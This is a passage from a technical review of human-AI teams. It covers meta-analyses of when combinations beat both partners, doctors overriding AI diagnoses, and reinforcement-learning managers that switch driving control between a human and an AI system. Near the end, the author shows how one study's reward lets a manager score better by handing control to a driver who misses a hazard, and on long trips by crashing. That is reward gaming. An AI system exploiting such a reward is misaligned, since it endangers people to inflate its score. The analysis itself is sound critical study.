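If the partners' errors were independent and people never abandoned an answer they shared with the AI system, the formula for q gives a rough estimate of how often participants settled disputes correctly. In the bird task, the estimate is about 86%, and 61% was enough to beat both partners. In the hotel task, it is about 60%, which is better than chance but below the 69% needed, and the participants made the AI system's results worse.

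A gap between the partners raises the required q by the same amount whichever of them is better, but the losses occurred when the AI system was better, so something else must contribute. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so one of the two agents was also choosing between them. A person who mostly keeps their own answers scores close to what they would score alone. If that score is higher than the AI system's, deferring to the AI system in a few well-chosen cases is enough to beat both partners, but if it is lower, the person has to defer often just to match the AI system. This could help explain the losses, along with a factor Vaccaro and colleagues suggest: people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI system.

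*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own.

### How doctors settled their disagreements

The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed allow a direct check because they record who was right in each case. Doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI system, and the two on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used real ones.

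The last three columns of this table follow from the counts that Campagner and colleagues publish.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI system alone | Final decision | Perfect selection | Disputes settled correctly | Share needed to beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 55% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 52% | 68% |
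| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 56% | 57% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 58% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 86% | 52% |

The combination beat both partners in the studies of colitis, colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, the same three in which doctors settled a large enough share of disputes correctly. That match follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The knee scan result is more surprising, because doctors settled only 248 of 507 disputes correctly, slightly fewer than expected from a coin toss.

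In all four studies where the combination fell short, the AI system was the better partner. The counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the doctors gave way to it too rarely, although the paper calls the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. In those four studies, the doctors kept their own answer in more than two thirds of the disputes. With the knee scans, the AI system was right and the doctor wrong in 284 disputes, and the doctors kept their wrong answer in 238 of them. They abandoned a correct answer in only 21 of the 223 disputes where they had been right.

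In all seven studies, the human and the AI were both wrong more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. For the simulated AI systems, this may partly reflect how the researchers chose the errors, so the two real systems are more useful evidence. With the spinal X-rays, both partners were wrong in 4.9% of cases, close to the expected 4.7%. With the colorectal lesions, both were wrong in 13% of cases, about twice the expected 6.3%, presumably because some lesions were hard for anyone to classify.

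Perfect selection would have beaten the doctors' final decisions by about 7 to 17 percentage points, but no manager could have achieved all of that gain, because perfect selection counts lucky guesses as successes. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, so perfect selection would score 75%, but a manager that couldn't tell which answer was right would score 50%.

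A final decision can also differ from both agents' initial answers. In the X-ray study, doctors reached the right answer in 10 cases where both they and the AI system had started with a wrong one, and a wrong answer in 16 cases where both had started right. A manager that only chooses between the two initial answers would have prevented the 16 mistakes but missed the 10 corrections. Combining what both agents perceive might produce such corrections by design.

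### Practice, feedback and newer AI systems

Most people in these experiments did not get the kind of feedback that a manager learns from. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback.

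Combinations with feedback had a g of +0.12 relative to the better partner, compared with −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI system explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, g was +0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), and with explanations alone it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive until people learn when to distrust it.

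This evidence is thin because only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues call it tentative. Still, it fits the case for training a manager on outcomes, because it suggests that some of the losses come from people having no chance to learn whom to trust.

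Better AI systems have not removed the losses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which may have meant the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI assistance did better than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI system alone, and there the combination fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

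AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers for this update. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an AI model from a different developer do the same. They consider their own checks too small to establish how reliable the process is. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually appear some time after the AI systems they test.

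Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis came close to testing delegation. They assigned different parts of a task to the person and the AI system in advance. Their effect size (g) was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results, relative to the better partner, than those without it. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat the finding as exploratory. A division of labour fixed in advance is also closer to a Fitts list than to a learned manager.

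## Switching control as a decision process with costs

The doctors who read spinal X-rays alongside an AI system judged one case at a time, and a wrong diagnosis on one scan did not affect the next. Learning to defer developed around problems of this kind. The model that answers or defers is usually a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Early versions applied a fixed penalty to every case they deferred. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues later included the human expert's decisions in the penalty.

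With one expert, the loss on a case x whose right answer is y is

$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y] & \text{if the classifier answers} \\ c(x,y) & \text{if it defers} \end{cases}$$

Here h(x) is the classifier's answer, so the first line equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expert's cost c(x, y) might be 1 for a wrong answer plus a small amount for the expert's time. This loss is hard to minimise by small adjustments because it jumps between values, so researchers train on a smoother substitute.

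Experts usually have time for only some of the cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for a given classifier and a given share of cases that people can take, the best rule is a threshold based on the model's and the human's errors on each case. If a clinic's doctors can read 20 scans out of 100, they should get the 20 on which they would improve most on the model. These may not be the 20 on which the model is least sure, because the doctors may find those just as hard.

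### When one choice shapes the next

A threshold of this kind can lead to bad decisions on a road, because each decision changes the situation that follows. In an invented example, a road has three lanes, and driving over grass costs 2, hitting a stone costs 4 and hitting another car costs 10. The managed car starts in the middle lane, moves forward one row at a time and can shift by one lane with each move.

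| | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second row ahead | Car | Stone | Clear |
| First row ahead | Clear | Stone | Grass |

A driver who looks only one row ahead goes left at no cost, but then has to choose between the car and the stone, for a total cost of at least 4. A driver who looks two rows ahead crosses the grass on the right and continues on clear road, for a total of 2. A manager that evaluates the two drivers one decision at a time would compare 0 with 2 and pick the short-sighted one.

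The choice of driver also affects what the manager can learn. A clinic's next scan doesn't depend on who read the last one, but a car driven by the AI system may end up in places the human would never have taken it. In that case, records of the human driving alone are little help in predicting how the human would cope there.

### Two layers and three costs

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues posted their switching model in 2020, and the version that passed peer review is the better guide to its details. In it, Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, split each time step into two layers. The first runs from the manager's choice of agent dₜ to that agent's action aₜ, and the second from the action to the next state. Over an episode of L steps, the total cost is

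$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \big[\, c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

The environment cost c_e covers what happens on the road, such as hitting a stone. The cost of control c_c is added for every step an agent is in control, and a designer can use it to limit how much the person has to drive. The switching cost c_x applies only when the controlling agent changes. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so the manager minimizes the expected total cost.

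The manager chooses who is in control using the rule dₜ = πₜ(sₜ, dₜ₋₁), which depends on both the state of the road, sₜ, and the previous controller, dₜ₋₁. The previous controller matters because switching has a cost. In a hypothetical stretch of fog, a collision costs 100, each switch costs 3, and the risk of collision per step is 3% with the human in control and 1% with the AI system. Ignoring a small correction because a car can crash only once, the AI system lowers the expected cost by 2 per step. If the human is in control when the fog begins and should be in control again when it ends, using the AI system requires two switches, which cost 6 in total. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the fog lasts more than three steps.

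Now let the fog have two steps left. The right choice depends entirely on who already has the wheel.

| In control now | Cost of keeping this agent until the fog ends | Cost of changing now |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 × 1 + 3 = 8 |
| AI system | 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 |

The road, the fog and both drivers are the same in the two rows, yet the manager should leave the human in control in one row and the AI system in control in the other. A rule based only on the road would have to choose the same driver in both.

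A real manager rarely knows how long fog will last. If each foggy step has a one in five chance of being the last, the fog lasts five steps on average, so switching saves an average of 10 at a cost of 6. Switching is the right decision, even though 36% of the time the fog will lift within two steps and the switch will save less than it costs.

Changing the cost of control moves the break-even point. If each step of human control costs 1, perhaps because driving in fog is tiring, switching to the AI system saves 3 per step, and the fog only has to last more than two steps for the switch to be worthwhile. The policy πₜ depends on the time step t for a similar reason, since near the end of an episode too few steps remain for the savings to exceed the cost of switching.

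Recording the previous controller also lets the manager keep separate estimates for a driver who has just taken over and one who was already driving. Balazadeh and colleagues note that their theory still holds if an agent's actions depend on who was in control just before. But the manager can tell these two cases apart for only one step after a handover. To represent a driver who needs several seconds to become effective, the state would also have to include the time since the handover.

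### Learning the drivers and the road separately

The manager could calculate the best rule if it had every probability. It starts without them, so it has to estimate what each driver does in each state and what happens in the world after each action. The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, is a modified version of the general-purpose method UCRL2 ("MC" stands for multiple confidence sets). It repeats four steps.

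The algorithm first estimates probabilities by counting. If the human was in control in some state 50 times and steered left 20 times, the estimated probability that the human steers left in that state is 0.4. The algorithm makes the same kind of estimate for the road by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, whichever driver took the action.

Next, it puts a margin around each estimate. For driver d in state s, after k − 1 episodes, the true probabilities p_d should satisfy

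$$\lVert p_d - \hat p_d \rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2 \log\!\big( (k-1)^7 L^7 |S|\,|D|\, 2^{|A|+1} / \delta \big)}{\max\{1, N_k(s,d)\}}}$$

The left side is the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the true and estimated probabilities. N_k(s, d) is the number of times driver d has been in control in state s, and |S|, |D| and |A| are the numbers of states, drivers and actions. δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Apart from the effect of the logarithm, which grows slowly, the margin halves when the number of observations quadruples. The margin for the road has the same form, but with |A| in place of |D|, and the exponent of 2 is |S| + 1 instead of |A| + 1.

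In the third step the algorithm plans, and it does so optimistically. Among all the drivers and roads that fit within the margins, it assumes the most favourable. It works backwards from the end of the episode, a technique known as dynamic programming:

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[ c_c(d') + c_x(d',d) + \min_{p_{d'}} \sum_a p_{d'}(a \mid s) \Big( c_e(s,a) + \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big]$$

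This is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, given state s and previous controller d. For each candidate d′, the calculation adds the cost of control, any switching cost, the immediate cost on the road and the expected future cost. It starts from the last step, after which the future cost is zero.

Finally, the manager runs one episode with the resulting rule, adds what happened to the counts and starts again.

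The manager explores because its estimates are optimistic. If a driver has little experience of fog, the margin of uncertainty around that driver's skill is wide enough to include excellent driving, so the manager gives that driver control. If the driver does poorly, the margin shrinks until it no longer includes excellent driving, and the manager stops choosing that driver in fog.

### What the regret bound promises

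Balazadeh and colleagues measure learning by regret, the extra cost the manager runs up compared with a manager that knew all the probabilities and followed the best rule from the start. Over T steps in total, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R(T) \;\le\; \rho_1 L \sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T \log\tfrac{|S||D|T}{\delta}} \;+\; \rho_2 L |S| \sqrt{|A|\,T \log\tfrac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants. The first term comes from learning the drivers and the second from learning the road. Ignoring the logarithms, both grow with the square root of T. A hundred times as many steps allow ten times as much regret, so the bound on the average excess cost per step falls to a tenth. A manager that kept making the same mistake would instead have regret that grew in proportion to T.

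For a single team, the separate estimates give no theoretical advantage. UCRL2 treats "the human drives" as one action and learns directly which states follow it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound is L|S|√(|D|T), while the larger term in UCRL2-MC's bound is L|S|√(|A|T). For a car with two drivers (|D| = 2) and three possible actions (|A| = 3), UCRL2-MC therefore has a slightly worse guarantee. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and the two methods performed about equally in their single-team simulations.

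The advantage appears when many teams drive on similar roads, as with a carmaker that collects data from a whole fleet. What happens when a car steers left towards a stone is the same whoever is steering, so every team's experience can improve one shared estimate of the road. Each team then has to learn only its own drivers. UCRL2 cannot share in this way, because its estimates mix the road with the habits of a particular person. For N teams, again without constants and logarithms, the bounds are

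$$\text{UCRL2-MC: } L|S|\sqrt{|A|NT} + NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|T} \qquad\qquad \text{UCRL2: } NL|S|\sqrt{|D|T}$$

The driving simulation has about 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers per team. With those numbers, the expression for UCRL2-MC is about 26% larger than the one for UCRL2 with a single team, 9% smaller with two teams and 57% smaller with ten. These percentages compare worst-case limits, and the constants left out of the expressions could change them.

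The road takes more data to learn than the drivers do, because its margins are wider for the same number of observations. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 on the measure used here, so a margin above 2 rules nothing out. After 5,000 episodes of ten steps, with δ at 0.05, it takes about 45 observations of a driver in a state to bring the margin below 2. For an action in a state it takes nearly 700, because the algorithm has to allow for 1,875 possible next states. Even 20,000 episodes give an average of only 36 observations for each pair of state and action, though common pairs come up far more often.

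### A simulated road with changing traffic

In the simulation, the car drives ten rows along a three-lane road with the same costs as the lane example: 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for a car. Traffic is absent, light or heavy, with other cars filling 0%, 10% or 20% of the cells. The traffic level nearly always stays the same from one row to the next. The manager's state consists of the traffic level, the cell the car is on and the three cells it can reach next.

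The AI system learned to drive on roads that began without traffic, so it had little practice at avoiding cars. The human driver is simulated by a formula that estimates the cost of each of the three cells, with some random error, and steers toward the cell with the lowest estimated cost. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the simulated driver chooses grass over clear road about 24% of the time, but chooses another car over clear road only about 0.02% of the time. Because it often makes mistakes when the difference in cost is small but rarely when it is large, the AI system is better on empty roads and the simulated human is better in traffic.

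Over 20,000 episodes, the manager learned to leave the AI system in control when traffic was low and to switch to the human as it increased. Its regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret of either driver alone grew steadily. Balazadeh and colleagues ran the experiment once without penalties and once with a penalty of 0.1 per switch and 0.2 per step of human control. Without the penalties, the manager used the human more often in heavy traffic.

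The penalty for a switch is 0.1, which is a twentieth of the penalty for driving over grass and a hundredth of the penalty for meeting a car. The experiment therefore shows that a manager can learn with a small switching penalty, but it hardly tests penalties large enough that a good manager would leave the worse driver in control for a while to avoid a switch.

As the theory predicts, UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than UCRL2 over 5,000 episodes in the test with ten teams. The teams shared the same AI system, but each had a different simulated human, some nearly exact in their estimates and others much noisier. UCRL2-MC also did better with 100 teams on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent has to keep swimming against a current.

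### Training the AI system to fill the gaps

Balazadeh and colleagues treat both drivers as fixed. An AI system meant to share the driving could instead be trained to specialise in what the human does badly. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the AI system and the manager together in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, where "triage" means deciding who acts.

Training has two stages. In the first, both learn from 60,000 recorded episodes of the human driving alone, so nobody has to hand control to an untrained system. In the second, they continue to learn while the human and the AI system share the driving, to account for how people behave when control switches repeatedly, which the recordings cannot show.

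The test road again has three lanes and the same costs, but each driver now mistakes one kind of obstacle for clear road. Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with the human alone, an AI system trained to drive alone, and a manager choosing between the human and an AI system that had stopped learning after the first stage. They scored each on 1,000 new episodes of 20 steps.

When the human could not recognise cars and the AI system could not recognise grass, the jointly trained pair did better than either driver alone, with the AI system in control about 45% of the time. In a second scenario, the AI system recognised everything, but each step under its control carried a penalty of 1, which represented a person's wish to keep driving. The AI system's share of control fell to about 25%, and the manager switched to it to get out of dangerous situations.

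In both of these scenarios, the manager with the fixed AI system did about as well as the jointly trained one. Joint training made a difference in a third scenario, where the human never recognised grass and failed to recognise cars at the moment of taking over, while the AI system could not recognise stones. In one example, the manager with the fixed AI system gave the human control because of a stone ahead, and the human, who had just taken over, steered into a car. The jointly trained manager had learned to leave the AI system in control in that situation.

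In Straitouri and colleagues' setup, the manager's input includes the state of the road but not who was in control a moment ago, and there is no switching cost. The manager can learn that giving the human control in certain places tends to end badly, but it cannot distinguish a human who has just taken over from one who has been driving for a while. Adding the previous controller to the state, as Balazadeh and colleagues do, would let it make that distinction.

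The manager's state also lists the true contents of the next six rows of road, including obstacles that one of the drivers cannot recognise, so the manager only has to learn which obstacles each driver cannot recognise. A real manager would lack this information about the road.

### Charging by the step or by the switch

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) centers on a per-step penalty for taking control, like the one in the second scenario. It adds one "lazy" action to an ordinary Markov decision process. When the agent takes this action, it leaves the decision to a default policy, which could be a person, a simple program or even random choice. The agent receives a penalty η for every step on which it acts for itself. Unlike the manager in the other studies, this agent both decides when to take control and chooses the actions once it has control.

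The best rule compares the penalty with what Jacq and colleagues call the lazy-gap:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\big[ Q(s,a) \big]$$

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, including future penalties, and π̄ is the default policy. The gap is the benefit of choosing the best action now over letting the default choose. The agent should take control when the gap is larger than η and otherwise leave the choice to the default. It never takes control if η is too high and always does if η is too low. At values in between, the states in which it takes control show where the default policy falls short, which Jacq and colleagues value as a way to interpret what the agent has learned. On Atari games, with defaults as poor as random button presses, their agents came close to DQN, a standard game-playing method, and sometimes beat it, while taking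 control in only some states.

Penalizing each step of AI control leads to different behaviour from penalizing each switch. In the invented fog example, the AI system saves 2 per step. With a penalty of 1.5 per step of AI control, it should take over for even a single step of fog. With a penalty of 2.5, it should never take over, however long the fog lasts. The length of the fog affects the decision only when there is a switching cost. A per-step penalty also does not discourage a manager from passing control back and forth at every step, since ten separate steps of AI control incur the same total penalty as ten in a row.

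*Timing is Everything* (2022) also assigns a cost to acting. Its method, LICRA, first learns whether to act at a given moment and then which action to take, and it can work within a fixed budget. The method suits problems where each action has its own cost, such as a trade with a broker's fee.

### Drivers that move at different speeds

All of these models assume that both agents choose from the same actions and act once per time step, but a person and an AI system may differ in more than skill. *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, a second 2023 study by Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, drops this assumption and requires only that both agents can reach the same places. They say their earlier work shares the assumption, including their 2022 paper on a cognitive framework for delegation.

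The test is a grid world, a maze of square cells with a start and a goal. Depending on the agent, a turn covers one, two or three cells. After delegating to the three-cell agent, the manager cannot step in until all three moves are over. The agents also differ in how often they move in a direction they did not intend. These mistakes are failures of action, not sensing, because every agent knows where the walls are.

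The manager gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for an ordinary turn, 10 for a turn that hits a wall and 100 for running out of time. Each turn also carries a penalty that depends on the chosen agent, but switching agents adds no penalty. In one set of tests, the agent penalties were 1, 4 and 7 for the agents that move one, two and three cells per turn. The total penalty for crossing six cells of clear corridor is then 12 with the one-cell agent and 16 with the three-cell agent. With the agent penalties reversed, the totals are 48 and 4.

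The manager observes only where the team ends up, not what the agents do. This is useful if one agent is a person whose individual actions are hard to record. But it also loses the separate estimates that let UCRL2-MC share between teams what it learns about the road.

Fuchs and colleagues compared the trained manager only with a random one. The trained manager earned more, and its results were higher and steadier when the agents made fewer mistakes. But when one agent is better than the other, a manager can outperform a random one and still do worse than the better agent working alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether these teams gained anything from having two members.

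### Deferral to changing experts

Research on learning to defer has since moved towards cases that arrive one after another. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system learns as cases arrive and the available experts change. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) is about correcting an expert's answer after asking for it, which a manager handing over a steering wheel cannot do. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites work by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues on deferral in time series whose behaviour shifts.

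The two-layer model addresses problems in which whoever has control now affects how hard the work will be for whoever has it later. Cases can arrive in sequence without this dependence. Tomorrow's electricity demand may follow a different pattern from today's, but it does not depend on which expert made today's forecast. The software-writing agents that Yan and colleagues studied are closer to the driving problem because control at one point does affect the later work.

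## A manager that chooses at every moment from what each agent sees

In the lane-driving simulations, the manager had information about what lay on the road ahead and only had to learn how each driver would deal with it. In Fuchs and colleagues' 2023 study of sensing failures, the manager doesn't have that information. It receives a picture of each driver's view and a few facts about the conditions, and ten times a second it chooses which driver should have control.

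The drivers also make a different kind of mistake from the agents in the group's earlier work. *Optimized Delegation between AI and Human Agents*, a conference poster by Fuchs, describes agents that sometimes take a wrong step on the way to a goal, with a probability fixed in advance. Their manager needs to learn which agent makes fewer wrong steps. In the sensing study, both drivers respond correctly to everything they detect, so the manager has to learn which views lead to trouble.

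### From two pictures to one choice

For a single decision at a foggy junction, with mud on the AI system's camera, the simulator draws the scene from above twice, once for each driver. The human's picture fades to grey with distance. The AI system's picture shows no fog but has a white rectangle where the mud blocks the view. The pictures can differ in size because each covers only the area its driver can sense.

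Each picture goes into its own convolutional neural network, a program that finds patterns in images by sliding small filters across them. One filter might respond to the edge of a rectangle and another to an even patch of grey. Later layers respond to combinations of these patterns, such as a car close to a white patch. Training adjusts the filters, so nobody designs them by hand. After each layer, the program rescales the numbers to a similar range and then replaces any negative ones with zero. Without this last step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

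Having two networks lets the manager interpret the same pattern differently for each driver. The program then joins their outputs into one long list of numbers and adds the context:

$$i_t = \big[\, c_H(o_t^H),\; c_{AI}(o_t^{AI}),\; f_t \,\big]$$

Here o stands for a driver's picture at time t, c for the network that processes it, and f for the context, which includes the weather, the light and the distance to the goal. Several more layers turn this list into two values, one for each driver. A driver's value estimates how well the trip will end if that driver has control now and the manager chooses well afterwards. The manager picks the driver with the higher value.

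Suppose the values are −181 for the human and −68 for the AI system. In this study, those are roughly the scores for a crash and a safe trip through a T-junction, so the manager gives the AI system control. A tenth of a second later, the manager repeats the calculation with two new pictures.

A network that estimates the value of each available action in this way is a deep Q-network. The Q is the Q(s, a) of the lazy-gap formula. For a small problem, a program can keep these values in a table, but no table could list every possible pair of pictures. A network can estimate values for new pictures from similar ones it has seen.

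In the standard training method, the program adjusts the network to bring each estimate v closer to a target y:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} R & \text{at the last step of the episode} \\ \gamma \max_{a} v(i_{t+1}, a) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

R is the reward at the end, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At first, only the last step has a target based on a real outcome. Once the network has learned the value of that step, that value becomes the target for the step before, and over many episodes information about the outcome reaches the first step. Fuchs and colleagues do not report their training settings, and their description does not make clear whether they used this method or credited every choice in a trip with the trip's final reward.

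The listed inputs do not include who is in control, which Balazadeh and colleagues made part of the manager's state. Without it, the manager cannot distinguish keeping the human in control from undoing a switch it made a tenth of a second ago. When the two values are close, small differences between one pair of pictures and the next may make it switch back and forth.

### One reward for the whole trip

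The manager receives a single reward, at the end of the episode:

$$R = \begin{cases} 100 - s_e - d_e & \text{if the car reaches its goal} \\ -100 - s_e - d_e & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s_e is the number of time steps, and d_e is the number of immediate reversals, in which control goes from the human to the AI system and back, or the other way round, within three consecutive steps. Each reversal is therefore penalized as much as a tenth of a second's delay. Other changes of control are not penalized. The manager could take control from the human for two steps, a fifth of a second, and give it back without a penalty.

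The fastest trip through the T-junction takes about 165 steps, so the best possible reward there is about −65. Every reward in the study is negative, and those closer to zero are better. A typical crash happens after about 84 steps, for a reward of −100 − 84 = −184.

A crash also ends the trip early, so the manager avoids the penalty for the remaining steps. Most safe trips through the T-junction score about −67, so a crash there lowers the manager's score by about 117 points, well below the 200 that separate success from failure in the formula. At the four-way junction, where trips are shorter and usually score about −25, a crash lowers the score by about 159 points.

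This would become a serious problem on longer trips. Ignoring reversals, a safe trip of s steps scores higher than a crash at step c only if

$$100 - s > -100 - c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s - c < 200$$

If reaching the goal took more than 20 seconds longer than crashing, the manager would get a better score by crashing. The trips in the study are too short for this to happen. Fuchs and colleagues suggest extending the method to longer routes, but the reward would have to change first.

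The paper explains its choice of a single reward with a textbook example about chess, in which a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even if it loses the game. Rewarding only the final result avoids this, but makes it hard to work out which choices led to that result.

Suppose the human has control for 60 steps, the AI system takes over, and the car crashes at step 84. All 84 choices led to the same score of −184. Perhaps only the choices between steps 65 and 75 mattered, because that was when the human could have seen the other car in time to brake. The manager can discover this only by comparing many trips. With two options at each of 165 steps, there are 2¹⁶⁵, or about 5 × 10⁴⁹, possible sequences of choices, though most differ in ways that don't affect the outcome.

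Exploration can also hide the important choices. A manager that picks a driver at random at every step will almost certainly put the capable one in control at least once in those ten steps, which may be enough to make the car brake. Many early trips may then end safely whatever the manager chooses at any one step, so their scores give little information about which choices matter.

### Two junctions and four cases

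Fuchs and colleagues ran the study in CARLO, a driving simulator that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2020. It moves simple shapes in short time steps and detects collisions. CARLO is much simpler than CARLA, a more realistic simulator that Fuchs and colleagues suggest for future work.

The study uses a four-way junction and a T-junction, both with two-lane roads. Cars accelerate at up to 1.2 metres per second squared and drive at up to 13.5 metres per second, slowing to 5.5 for left turns and 4.2 for right turns. Each car follows the shortest route to its goal. A driver who detects a slower car ahead slows down, and if two routes cross, one of the cars gives way. Only the managed car has impaired drivers.

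The scripted human and the AI system follow these rules in the same way. Each has settings at which it would succeed alone and others at which it would crash. Together, these give four cases: both drivers can succeed, only the human can, only the AI system can, or neither can.

This makes the right answer unusually clear. The manager only has to identify which of four situations it is in, and in two of them its choice should make no difference to safety. It never has to choose between a driver with a 60% chance of getting through and one with an 80% chance, or decide whether a small improvement is worth a handover.

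### No avoidable collisions, but many changes

The learned manager had no avoidable collisions in any scenario at either junction, but how often it changed drivers varied considerably. The ranges below show the average number of changes per trip in the three cases where at least one driver could succeed.

| Scenario | Changes, T-junction | Reversals, T-junction | Changes, four-way junction | Reversals, four-way junction |
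|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.0–6.1 | 0–2.0 | 1.0–5.0 | 0 |
| Fog | 4.6–10.8 | 0.3–3.4 | 0–2.0 | 0 |
| Night | 14.0–22.0 | 2.0–3.0 | 8.0–20.0 | 1.0–4.0 |
| Colour | 4.1–12.1 | 0–3.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 0–0.4 |
| Fog and colour | 21.5–30.6 | 8.6–16.5 | 0–1.0 | 0 |
| Night with noise | 6.2–10.5 | 1.1–3.3 | 3.2–16.0 | 0.1–5.2 |
| Fog with noise | 7.8–13.9 | 2.7–5.2 | 2.4–12.4 | 1.2–3.8 |

Some of these results are clear evidence that the manager learned to choose well. At the four-way junction in fog, when only the AI system could succeed, the manager made no changes and had no collisions, so it must have picked the AI system at the start and left it in control. The T-junction with fog and colour is harder to interpret. When both drivers could succeed there, the manager averaged 30.6 ordinary changes and 16.5 reversals on a trip of about 17 seconds. Fuchs and colleagues count the two separately,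 so together they come to nearly three a second. The manager does not seem to have settled on a driver.

The noise tests examine how the manager performs when its information about the conditions is slightly wrong. The simulator randomly varied the severity of the fog or darkness in the manager's pictures around its true level, so the manager might see thinner fog than the human faced. It still had no avoidable collisions. Fuchs and colleagues expected noise to make the two drivers look more alike and so lead to more changes. This happened in fog but not consistently at night. At the T-junction at night, when both drivers could succeed, ordinary changes fell from 22.0 to 6.2 per trip. It is hard to judge how demanding these tests were without knowing how much noise the researchers added.

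They also don't state the number of test episodes, but their results for the random manager provide a good estimate. In one set of trips at the four-way junction, with masks and only the human able to succeed, it had 18 avoidable collisions and an average reward of −82.0. A safe trip scores −25 and a crash −184, so the share of trips that ended in a crash was

$$\frac{82.0 - 25}{184 - 25} \approx 0.36$$

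If 18 collisions are 36% of the trips, there were 50 trips. The reported margin of ±21.2 also matches a 95% confidence interval for 50 trips, although the study doesn't explain what its margins mean. The learned manager's results also fit about 50 trips per case. Its margins for the number of changes are less plausible because they are all 0.0, even for averages such as 10.2, which are possible only if the number varied between trips.

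With no avoidable collisions in 50 independent trips, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Pooling the results from the different cases would lower this limit considerably if all the trips were different, but many were probably near-copies, which add little information. At the T-junction with masks, for example, the average reward when only the human could succeed was −67.0 ± 0.0. Fuchs and colleagues also do not say whether the test conditions differed from those in training, so the manager may never have been tested on an unfamiliar mask or level of fog.

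A few trips were unexpectedly fast. With masks at the four-way junction, when only the AI system could succeed alone, the manager changed drivers five times and scored −20.0, which means the trip took 120 steps. In the fog scenario, which reuses the AI system's settings, the AI system took 125 steps on its own. Letting the human drive part of the way therefore saved half a second, even though the human would have crashed alone. Since the drivers differ only in what they detect, the human probably didn't slow down for the other car because they hadn't noticed it.

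Because every step saved is worth a point, the manager earns more reward by giving control to a driver who fails to see the hazard, as long as the AI system takes over in time to prevent a crash. Doing this to save half a second would be dangerous on a real road, where a handover takes longer and its timing is less certain.

### A random manager that chooses less often

Fuchs and colleagues compared the learned manager with one that picks a driver at random. The random manager chose once every 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40 steps and kept that driver until the next choice. They did not let it choose at every step because it could then complete trips by switching constantly, which they considered an unfair advantage.

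In the worst cases it had 26 avoidable collisions in an estimated 50 trips, or about half. The table below totals its avoidable collisions across the five scenarios without noise. The percentages assume 50 trips per combination, or 500 per cell.

| Steps between choices | T-junction | Four-way junction |
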